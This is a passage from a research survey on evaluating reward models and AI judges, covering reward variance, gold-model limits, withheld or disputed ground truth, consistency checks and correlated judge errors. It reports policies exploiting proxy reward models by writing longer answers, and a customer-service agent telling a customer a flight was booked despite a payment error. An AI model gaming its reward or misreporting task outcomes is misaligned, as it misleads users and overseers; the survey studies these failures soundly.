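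*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar failure. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores mainly by producing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. A higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better policy, and it mattered more how easily the policy could exploit the reward model.

### Rankings without differences

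Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can be a poor choice for training a policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that accuracy does not measure reward variance, which is how much the reward model's scores differ across the answers that the policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt, each with 25% probability. From best to worst, they are D, C, B and A. Two reward models rank them correctly, so both have 100% accuracy. In policy-gradient training, the push on each answer is its probability times the difference between its score and the average score.

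| Answer | First model's score | Push | Second model's score | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.004 | 0 | −0.119 |
| B | 0.51 | −0.001 | 0.3 | −0.044 |
| C | 0.52 | +0.001 | 0.6 | +0.031 |
| D | 0.53 | +0.004 | 1 | +0.131 |

After one training step of size 1, the probability of D is 25.1% with the first model and 28.4% with the second, whose variance is about 1,100 times as large. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement. The bound is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so it is about ten times as long for the first model.

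More training doesn't always close the gap, because developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting policy. If the penalty is 0.1 per nat, the best possible policy for the first model gives D a probability of 29%, compared with 98% for the second. The difference in variance doesn't matter in best-of-n selection, because both models rank the answers identically and so always pick the same one.

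If these four answers were the only ones, a developer could fix the first model by stretching its scores to run from 0 to 1. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. But the problem remains if a reward model uses most of its scale on answers that the policy almost never writes. For example, it might score nonsense at −1 and every sensible answer close to 0.5.

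They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as the ground truth. They also reduced the variance of the ground truth's scores without changing the ranking. Policies trained on this perfectly accurate version improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models, some of which ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the improvement, at 0.94.

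For the first few passes, training with some of the less accurate reward models worked better than training with the ground truth. With longer training, this advantage disappeared and the true reward could start to fall. Higher reward variance speeds up training, but accuracy is still needed for training to increase the true reward.

Variance also depends on the policy, since different policies produce different answers. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that which one worked best depended on the language model being trained. A leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score can't show this.

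Shang and colleagues add that some reward model errors help training. If a policy often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes an excellent one, training on the true reward can first make the mediocre answer more common and then get stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score avoids this. They designed versions of accuracy that weight each error by how much it harms training. These usually predicted the final policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

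Other researchers report more success with new kinds of test. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, check whether a reward model's internal representation of an answer contains information about six qualities, such as correctness and harmlessness. They found that scores on this test correlate strongly with the results of PPO training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do. A test can therefore be useful for choosing a reward model even if general accuracy isn't enough.

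### Why the robot result looks better

RoboReward reports a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and policy performance, much higher than the figures for language models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments differ in several ways that affect the correlation.

| Experiment | Reward models | Optimisation | Link between accuracy and policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113, widely varied | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
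| Wen and colleagues | 10, varied by reversing labels | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | 0.64 |
| Lai and colleagues | A few, with similar accuracy | Reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9, all high-scoring | Training on preference pairs | Negative on the original RewardBench |

The most important difference is probably the range of quality. The robot experiment included an untrained reward model and a fully trained one, while the graders in *R-Align* ranged only from about 73% to 76% accuracy on HelpSteer3. If the robot reward models had varied a quarter as much in accuracy, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would have been about 0.35 instead of 0.83. The robot result and the *R-Align* result could therefore both be true of the same kind of reward model.

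The choice of test outputs helps explain why one of two equally accurate graders ruined its policy, which the narrow range can't explain. Benchmarks for language models usually contain answers from many different models, and a reward model can be good at judging these but bad at judging the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model entirely on the policy's own answers. It correctly ranked 66% of pairs from the policy and 63% of pairs from elsewhere. Another, trained on none of the policy's answers, correctly ranked 59% of pairs from the policy and 76% of the others. The second would score higher on a benchmark built from other models' answers, but the first was better for training. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers, so the source of the test answers may matter less when all the reward models have been trained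 on similar data.

The amount of optimisation also differs. Picking the best of 16 answers moves only 1.8 nats from the starting policy, and every candidate is something that policy would already write. Reinforcement learning can make an extremely rare answer common, and the held-out pairs may include nothing like it. The robot policies started from demonstrations, so they probably stayed closer to familiar behaviour. For language models, the link between held-out accuracy and the resulting model's quality was weaker for PPO than for best-of-n in both experiments that tried both methods.

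### What a gold model cannot show

A gold model can score millions of new answers, so researchers can see when a policy starts to exploit its proxy, how this depends on the proxy's size and data, and whether a remedy delays it. But they can't transfer the exact stopping point to a real task, because the α and β in the formulas come from fitting gold scores, and a developer whose only reward model is the proxy has no gold scores.

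The experiments also can't show that the gold model is right. Suppose the gold model gives extra points for long answers that readers don't find any better. The proxy learns this from the gold model's labels, the policy writes longer answers, and both scores go up, so the experiment records an improvement when readers have gained nothing. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. They add that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, so results with a gold model might not carry over to human preferences.

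Wen and colleagues also used models trained on deliberately reversed labels as the gold model, including one with 15% of its labels reversed. They could calculate a proxy's accuracy and its policy's regret just as easily when that model was treated as the truth, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether the gold model's judgements are good.

Frick and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to vote, but the cost limited them to nine reward models. They also note that people don't always prefer the correct answer.

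## Truth that is withheld, late, disputed or missing

Researchers use a gold model when they can't consult ground truth for a task. People use "no ground truth" to describe five different situations. In four of them, a true value can exist but researchers can't read it when they need it, so the access premise of the validation argument fails. In the other, competent people disagree about the right answer, so the existence premise fails.

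### Values that exist but are out of reach

An oracle can exist but be unusable during scoring. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds and bookings for an airline. In a simulator, a program can check whether the agent left the database in the correct state. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a check in a live system could mean issuing the refund or placing the order just to grade the agent. Researchers can still test a grader in the simulator if they hide the program's verdicts from it.

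Sometimes a grader can be checked against the truth only later. For example, a language model might forecast in March a 70% chance that a bill will pass by December, and a grader might score the forecast on its reasoning. In December, researchers can calculate the forecast's Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. It is 0.09 if the bill passes and 0.49 if it fails. Even if 70% is the right probability, the forecast will get the worse score 30% of the time, so researchers need many resolved forecasts to tell whether the grader gives better forecasts higher scores.

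Mathematical proofs can be checked more conclusively than forecasts. Suppose a grader marks a written proof today, and next year someone translates it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. If the translation succeeds and states the same theorem, the theorem is true. If it fails, the proof may have a gap, or the translator may have run out of time. People are also more likely to translate proofs that look right, so the checked proofs are not a random sample of those the grader marked. For both forecasts and proofs, the remaining test is to store the grader's scores and compare them with the truth once it is known, but by then the policy may be producing a different kind of output.

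In the third situation, a correct answer exists but nobody can ever find it out. If a medieval town's burial records burned, nobody can check an answer that the plague killed 4,000 people there. Researchers can still test the grader on towns whose records survive. They can also look for contradictions, such as full marks for both 4,000 and 9,000 as the same town's death toll.

Other tasks have many good answers and no reference answer. One short story can be better than another, so a true quality may exist, but there is no correct story to compare them with. Researchers can still test a grader by cutting the ending off a story that readers like and checking that the score falls. This tests the grader only on the kinds of damage that researchers think of.

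### When competent people disagree

Whether an online comment is toxic may have no single right answer. Developers usually test a toxicity grader by asking several people to label each comment, treating the majority label as the truth, and counting how often the grader agrees with it.

There is a good case for using the majority label, because people make careless mistakes and voting removes many of them. If a comment has a right label and each of five raters independently finds it 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. Some disagreement is just inconsistency, which SAGE, a test of AI judges, also measured in people. A moderator also has to either remove the comment or leave it up, so a single label suits the decision. In simulations from *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), collecting three ratings per item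 instead of one helped more in choosing a grader than using a better measure of agreement did.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that a majority label can hide rating indeterminacy, which extra raters won't reveal. In rating indeterminacy, a single rater may consider both "toxic" and "non-toxic" reasonable labels for a comment, because the comment lacks context or the instructions don't define toxicity precisely. A forced-choice form allows only one answer, so it leaves no record of the other label. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, which is every label the rater considers reasonable.

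The table shows two made-up comments. Everyone who accepts both labels for comment 2 picks "toxic" 60% of the time when forced to choose.

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who accept only "toxic" | 60% | 0% |
| Raters who accept only "not toxic" | 40% | 0% |
| Raters who accept both | 0% | 100% |
| Forced-choice votes for "toxic" | 60% | 60% |
| Response sets that include "toxic" | 60% | 100% |

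The moderator of a children's website might want to remove any comment that at least 80% of people could reasonably call toxic. That rule removes comment 2 and keeps comment 1, but the two comments get the same votes and would even with a million raters. The votes don't identify the response sets, just as the episode totals didn't identify a single reward model. Guerdan and colleagues prove that votes identify the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that raters are told what to do when several labels seem reasonable. A "maybe" option for raters who accept both labels would be enough here.

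This affects the choice of grader because people and language models may resolve the same doubt differently. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Graders chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 30% worse than graders chosen with response sets. On toxicity, Mistral Small ranked first by response sets but second worst by forced choice, which ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first.

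The comments in the toxicity experiment came from a public dataset that has only forced-choice labels, one of which combines "not toxic" with "hard to say". Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume what share of the raters who chose that label would also have accepted "toxic", and the result depends on that share. They varied it in an analysis of five graders. At zero, Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions matched people's on 61% of comments and Mistral Small's on only 6%. At 30%, the figures were 55% and 84%. This suggests that Mistral Small called nearly every comment toxic, which is right only if most people would accept that label for nearly every comment. The experiment therefore can't settle which grader is better, but it shows that the answer can depend on how many raters would have accepted a second label, which the dataset doesn't record.

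A majority label is a reasonable target when the instructions settle the borderline cases and the remaining disagreement comes from mistakes. Otherwise, researchers can compare the grader's response sets with people's and let the grader's users decide how to treat comments with two reasonable labels.

### Hiding known answers from the grader

When a true value exists but cannot be obtained, the main remedy is to test the grader on other cases where somebody knows the answer. Developers hide the answer from the grader, compare its grades with the truth, and then use the grader where no answer is known.

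Quinn and colleagues used this test on a method for improving an agent judge's rubric. They recorded episodes from τ-bench, a simulator of airline and retail customer service in which a program checks the final database. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both the agent and the judge. As the judge, it graded training episodes with a generic rubric. A language model then read episodes the judge had misgraded, along with their true outcomes, and rewrote the rubric. After about 200 judgements, they kept the rubric whose grades best matched the true outcomes of 26 other episodes. They tested it on 62 episodes from unseen tasks, with the true rewards hidden from the judge.

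| | Generic rubric | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes passed, out of 52 | 9 | 6 |
| Successful episodes passed, out of 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 77.4% |

In one of the three failures that only the rewritten rubric caught, the booking system had returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. Quinn and colleagues describe the drop in false passes from 9 to 6 as "about half", although it is only a third. The difference in accuracy isn't statistically significant (p = 0.248), and a judge that failed every episode would have been 83.9% accurate. On a shopping task, the judge still passed 22 of 47 failures with the rewritten rubric, compared with 23 with the generic one.

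The most useful result may be that six of the eight customer-service episodes the judge passed with the new rubric were failures. An agent trained on those verdicts would be rewarded mostly for failing, and a developer who had only live episodes would have had no way to tell that the verdicts were wrong.

In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how removing the reference answer changes judges' verdicts. They gave three voice models spoken requests from Confetti, a benchmark of conversations in which an assistant should call a software tool. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged each response twice, once with the correct tool call in view and once without it. The table gives the percentage of responses they judged correct.

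| Model judged | Both judges, with reference | Both judges, without | GPT-5 alone, with | GPT-5 alone, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 80.4 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77.4 | 83.6 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 69.6 | 76.6 | 70.8 | 76.3 |

Without the reference, the average scores rose by about 5 to 7 points. The order of the three models stayed the same on average, but GPT-5 alone put Qwen3-Omni first. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the Gemini model 89.2 without the reference, which kept that model first on average. Laskar's team noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to favour the Gemini model and recommends using several judges.

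Some of the rise may not be error. In one conversation, a user asked about the capital of Jamaica, and the model correctly answered Kingston. The reference was a search for "capital of Jamaica", so both judges marked the answer wrong when they had the reference and right when they didn't. The judges were too lenient without the reference if the assistant was being tested on following company procedure, but if the test was whether the user got a correct answer, the reference was too narrow. A withheld-answer test counts every disagreement as the grader's mistake, so researchers have to read some disagreements before they trust the error rate.

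### Ranking rewards with an assumed expert

These tests require someone to know the truth. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) instead assume that an expert's policy is optimal for the unknown true reward. Their measure, the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), evaluates a reward model for a control task using pairs of episodes that start in the same state, one preferred and one rejected. They assume that all the preferred episodes come from that one expert.

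1. From the preferred episodes, estimate Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and letting the expert continue.
2. Train a policy to imitate the rejected episodes.
3. Move this policy towards the expert in small steps, saving several versions. Each step multiplies an action's probability by exp(A/α) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A is the action's Q minus the policy's average Q in that state, and α controls the size of the step.
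4. Rank the saved policies by their returns under the reward model being tested. PPAC is the correlation between this ranking and the order in which the policies were made, averaged over the starting states.

Suppose two actions have equal probabilities and Q values of 10 and 8. A is then 1 for the first and −1 for the second. With α = 2, the first action's probability rises from 50% to 73%. If a reward model ranks five saved policies correctly except for swapping the last two, the correlation is 0.9.

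The method depends on later policies being better than earlier ones. Wang and colleagues state that exact Q values guarantee this, but there are exceptions, because Q assumes that the expert takes over after the next action. For example, suppose a fast road is worth 10 to a driver who completes it and 0 to one who crashes, while a slow road is worth 5 to anyone. The expert always completes the fast road. A beginner chooses each road half the time and completes the fast one 1% of the time, for an average return of 2.55. One step with α = 10 raises the beginner's chance of choosing the fast road to 62%, but raises the chance of completing it to only 2.7%, so the average return falls to about 2.05.

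Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on two tasks for which they knew the true reward. The tasks were DoorKey, in which an agent fetches a key and opens a door to reach a goal, and HalfCheetah, the running robot. They built five reward models for each task.

| Reward model | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 0.98 | 0.99 |
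| True reward plus a small bonus for a second goal | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| True reward plus a large bonus for a second goal | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The true reward scored close to 1 on both tasks, so the saved policies were in nearly the right order. The first four reward models got a perfect score of 1 on an earlier measure, which only checks whether a reward model favours the preferred episodes over the rejected ones.

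The test conditions favoured PPAC, however, because the experts were policies that Wang and colleagues had trained on the true reward. PPAC's main assumption, that the expert is optimal, was therefore close to true, but human experts are rarely optimal. PPAC also never produces a policy better than its expert, so it can't test whether a reward model would score a better policy higher. Its policies may also never reach the place where a reward model is badly wrong, just as the expert coverage in Mirage missed the bad spot. Wang and colleagues accept that a high score certifies a reward model only for what the supplied episodes cover.

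### Manufactured failures

Developers who can't find enough cases with known answers can make some. MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, uses language-model judges to flag faults such as unsafe advice or false claims in its products' output. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the analysts who read the flags. A second judge did not confirm 94% of 140,000 flags. In one case, an upgrade to the underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not changed.

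To reduce the false alarms, the team softened the rubrics, chose a model for each of 21 judges, and ran many of the judges several times. Those judges raise a flag only if every run finds a failure. On 2,482 test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and correct flags rose from 24 to 43.

A lenient judge could also miss real failures, so the team wrote 570 responses with severe, unmistakable faults. People reviewed each one and dropped the borderline cases. The new judges caught all 570. Before the changes, the mathematics judge had caught only 73.3% of its cases.

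Each judge had between 12 and 79 cases. For a judge that caught 12 out of 12, the 95% interval for its true catch rate has a lower limit of 73.5%, and for 79 out of 79 the lower limit is 95.4%. Even these lower limits are optimistic, because the team used the same failures to choose the final settings and, for the most serious categories, rejected any setting that missed one.

A perfect score on severe failures is also weak evidence of how well a judge detects subtle ones. If each of five independent runs spots a severe failure 99% of the time, all five do so 95% of the time. If the rate per run is 60% for a subtle failure, all five spot it only 8% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure performance on moderate failures, and they say this rule would be unsuitable for moderating live conversations, which MagicSchool handles with a separate system.

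### The transfer premise

Applying any of these results to new cases requires a sixth premise, transfer. The grader must make the same kinds of error, at the same rates, on cases with and without known answers.

Without this premise, a good test result is consistent with a wide range of overall accuracy. If 60% of a developer's cases have known answers and the grader is right on 90% of those, its accuracy over all the cases could be anywhere from 54% to 94%. If we assume that its accuracy transfers to the remaining cases, the overall figure is 90%.

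A grader's measured error rate is most plausibly transferable to unchecked cases when the checked cases are chosen at random. An airline could randomly pick one live conversation in twenty and pay staff to investigate what happened. The grader's error rate on those conversations would then apply to the rest, apart from sampling error. A small set of trusted labels can also help correct a grader's bias, if someone can supply them for the right kind of case. Neither approach works for the plague town, because nobody can find the answer there, however much they spend.

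Similar error rates on several different groups of known cases provide weaker support. The judge that Quinn and colleagues tested doesn't have this support. With the rewritten rubric, it passed 2 of 36 failed retail episodes (6%) but 4 of 16 failed airline episodes (25%). With the generic rubric, the rates were 6% and 44%. A developer who had tested it only on retail episodes would have badly underestimated its error rate on airline episodes, even though both come from the same simulator.

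Results on artificial cases can also fail to transfer to real ones. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that judges were substantially worse at grading mathematical reasoning by real students than reasoning by language models. Most tests of judges use text from language models, whose style and mistakes are more familiar to the judges.

Manufactured failures can themselves be faulty. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, asked language models to write true and false answers about Turkish texts and then had other models pick the true one. A judge called GLM was right 64% of the time, compared with 96% on an English benchmark. A setting meant for the judges' one-letter replies had cut many of the false answers to a few words, and the 32-point gap disappeared after Ballı corrected it. The statistical checks had all missed the fault. The low score persisted when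 the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and an experiment that changed which model wrote the answers seemed to confirm it. Ballı found the fault only by reading the answers.

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each condition before calculating anything. Another option is to make false answers by applying a fixed edit to true ones, such as changing the first number. In a test with 50 sentences, Ballı deliberately skipped the edit in 20, and a simple text comparison identified all 20. This comparison confirms that the text changed, but a grader that detects altered numbers may still miss the mistakes in a policy's own answers.

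Researchers can't directly check whether a grader's accuracy on cases with known answers carries over to cases without them, because measuring its errors requires the answers. Getting the answer to a case moves it into the first group. Answers that arrive late allow a partial check, because researchers can compare them with the earlier grades, but the cases still unresolved may differ from those already settled.

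### Answers the judge already knows

A judge may have learned the answer to a question in training, even when the answer is withheld from its prompt. Many questions with known answers appear in textbooks or on the internet, so a judge may do well on them by recalling the answer. It can't do this when nobody knows the answer.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, show how strongly judges can rely on prior knowledge. They took questions from four datasets, replaced each reference answer with a wrong one, and asked 13 judges whether a response matched the reference. Half of the responses did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table gives accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, where the wrong reference was a random answer of the same type.

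| Judge | Original reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

GPT-4o was no better than guessing at a task that required only comparing two pieces of text. The judges often rejected responses that matched the wrong reference. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own mistaken answer, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so the cause was the conflict with the judge's knowledge, not the replacement itself. More detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 largely avoided it, and the reasoning version of Qwen did much better than the ordinary one, so newer judges may be less affected.

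When a judge ignores a false reference, its verdict can still match the facts. But ignoring the reference causes errors when the reference is correct and the judge's training data is out of date, for instance after an election. High accuracy on familiar questions may also come from recall, whether or not the prompt includes a reference. A better test uses questions settled only after the judge's training data ended, such as last month's forecasts, because the judge then has to assess the reasoning without having seen the outcome.

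## Consistency and agreement as tests without labels

A developer who has no correct answers to compare against can still check a grader's verdicts for contradictions. If two verdicts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. The developer can also check whether several graders agree, but agreement is much harder to interpret than a contradiction.

### Proving an error without knowing the answer

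*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives a general method for finding contradictions in a model's answers. Researchers choose a relation P between inputs, which they can check themselves, and a relation Q that must hold between the true answers whenever P holds. If P holds but the model's answers violate Q, at least one answer is wrong. The method requires true answers to exist, but nobody has to know them.

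For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. Some checks also show the minimum size of the error. If a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, the total is 30 points too high, so at least one forecast is off by 15 points or more.

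Fluri and colleagues first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. People can see whether it wins a game but can't judge its evaluation of a single position, which runs from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). They used four checks:

- Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling should not change the evaluation.
- Swapping the two sides' positions should not change it either.
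- If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
- The evaluation should stay about the same after the engine's own recommended move.

| Check | Positions | Evaluations differ by over 0.1 | By over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
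| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after the move it had recommended. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by only a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large failures when they used an algorithm to look for inconsistent positions as when they sampled positions at random. Training a policy on a grader's scores can find the grader's rare errors in the same way.

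In the second test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models in 2023, answered forecasting questions. The table shows how often their answers broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the results for GPT-4 when it was prompted to work out the opposite question and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
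| Rewording doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Records and running totals move only one way over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The new prompt nearly eliminated the first kind of contradiction but didn't reduce the others, so training a grader to pass one check may not make it more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues also warn that finding no violations doesn't mean there are no errors.

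### Comparing answers in both orders

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built a consistency test for AI judges called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question twice, once in each order, and can call a tie. Feng and colleagues calculate two scores from the 30 verdicts:

- Intra-pair instability is the share of pairs for which swapping the order changes the result. It is 0 for a consistent judge.
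- Weak total order violation is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

In the easy version, the six answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are closer in quality.

| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Order violation, easy | Order violation, hard |
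|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.091 | 4.079 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.126 | 0.388 | 1.919 | 6.078 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.158 | 6.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.410 | 8.869 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.239 | 6.523 |

Across the 13 models tested, both scores nearly tripled from the easy version to the hard one. The hard version is closer to training, where a grader often has to choose between several answers from the same policy. Choosing the slightly worse of two similar answers does little harm by itself, but an inconsistent judge gives the policy a noisy signal about which small changes are improvements.

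The second score adds little information beyond the first. Each pair that fails the swap test needs at least one changed verdict, so an instability of 0.250 over 15 pairs accounts for 3.75 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.079 changes. Only the remaining 0.329 can come from contradictions between pairs, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

The order violation also gives a minimum number of errors. If the six answers have a true ranking, a judge whose verdicts are at least 6.7 changes away from any ranking must have made at least 6.7 errors, or 22% of the 30 verdicts, and may have made many more. Feng and colleagues compared the scores with the judges' error rates on two labelled benchmarks and found rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. But their 13 judges ranged from weak to very strong, so these correlations are less informative about how to choose between two good judges.

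The human scores come from 20 graduate students who judged 50 questions. Feng and colleagues conclude that human judgement is not a reliable gold standard. However, they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the scores reflect disagreement between people as well as each person's own inconsistency. An AI judge's score reflects only its own inconsistency, so the comparison is unfair to the students.

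Feng and colleagues also had judges write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair. This reduced instability by 16.1%, which suggests that the judges had been changing their criteria from pair to pair.

### One rule or fifty-seven

A rubric can itself cause contradictions in a judge's verdicts. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, November 2026) compared judges' verdicts on single rules with their verdicts on a set containing the same rules. A response that breaks one rule also breaks the set, so a judge contradicts itself if it finds that a response breaks a rule but not the set.

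In one case, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The response calls it generally safe and suggests trying it for a few weeks, but doesn't encourage the parent to contact a medical professional. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked the response against only a rule against giving regulated advice, it found a violation. When it checked 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how OpenAI's models should behave, it found no violations, even though the 57 included that rule.

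For every model tested, contradictions became more common as the set grew. The judges were almost always more lenient with the full set. Further training of the judge and clearer rules helped, but prompts that asked for structured reasoning didn't reliably do so.

The contradiction doesn't show which verdict is wrong. In another case, a response tells someone who feels "buzzed" to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B judged that the response violated a rule against encouraging illicit behaviour when given only that rule, but judged that it encouraged safety when given the full set. If one rule in a set can make an exception to another, the second verdict could be right. A developer who uses a long rubric as a reward should therefore state which rules take priority, and compare some of the grader's verdicts on the full rubric with its verdicts on each rule alone.

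### Identical answers

If two answers are identical, a tie is the only correct verdict. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, gave two judges 102 such pairs from RewardBench 2, using a neutral prompt and a stricter one. Neither judge ever preferred one copy over the other with either prompt, which puts the true rate of such preferences below 2.9% at 95% confidence.

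A judge that calls every pair a tie would also pass. Usami and colleagues therefore showed the judges the same answers paired with worse ones, in both orders. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Verdict, out of 204 | Neutral prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer | 168 | 120 |
| Tie | 1 | 67 |
| Worse answer | 35 | 16 |
| Invalid | 0 | 1 |

The strict prompt halved the number of wrong choices but produced so many ties that the judge failed the researchers' test of usefulness. Other judges passed with both prompts. In a larger test, one of them had no false preferences in 485 identical pairs and picked the better answer 79.7% of the time with the strict prompt, but only 37.7% of the time on the questions about following precise instructions.

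Comparing identical answers also can't reveal a bias towards some feature, because both copies have it. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, therefore made 200 pairs of answers with the same content, where one answer in each pair also had citations and source labels. GPT-5.5 preferred the version with citations 85.8% of the time. Source labels had a much stronger effect than extra length.

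Prompts that told the judges to ignore citations removed this preference, but some also produced ties when one answer was better. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 100 pairs in which the answer with citations left out a step of the evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs, but judges given the stricter prompts called some of those 91 ties. Having a model remove the citations before the judges compared the answers worked much better, and the judges then picked the better answer in at least 96.5% of cases.

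### A perfectly consistent bad grader

A grader that always prefers the longer answer would get a perfect 0 on both SAGE scores. It gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first, and it calls identical answers a tie. Its preferences also never form a cycle, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C.

Real judges can come close to this. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five models and found that the order of the answers had an effect of at most 0.04, while style had an effect of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly from a preference for formatted text over plain prose. Three of the models also preferred longer answers, but not simply because of word count, since all five nearly always preferred a complete answer to one cut short.

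A developer could catch the grader that rewards length by padding an answer with repetition and checking whether the score rises. This is a consistency check in Fluri and colleagues' sense. It works only because the developer already knows that repetition adds nothing and suspects the grader of rewarding it, so comparisons may never reveal a bias that nobody suspects.

Making a judge more consistent can make it less accurate. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that AI judges often give different ratings when run again with the same prompt. Turning off the randomness made the ratings repeatable but reduced their agreement with human ratings.

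### What agreement between judges shows

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.512 and exactly two with probability 0.384, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. The judges are unanimous in only 52% of cases, but they are right in 98.5% of those. If they instead make the same errors on the same cases, they always agree, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

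Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and a standard formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of independent votes:

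9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

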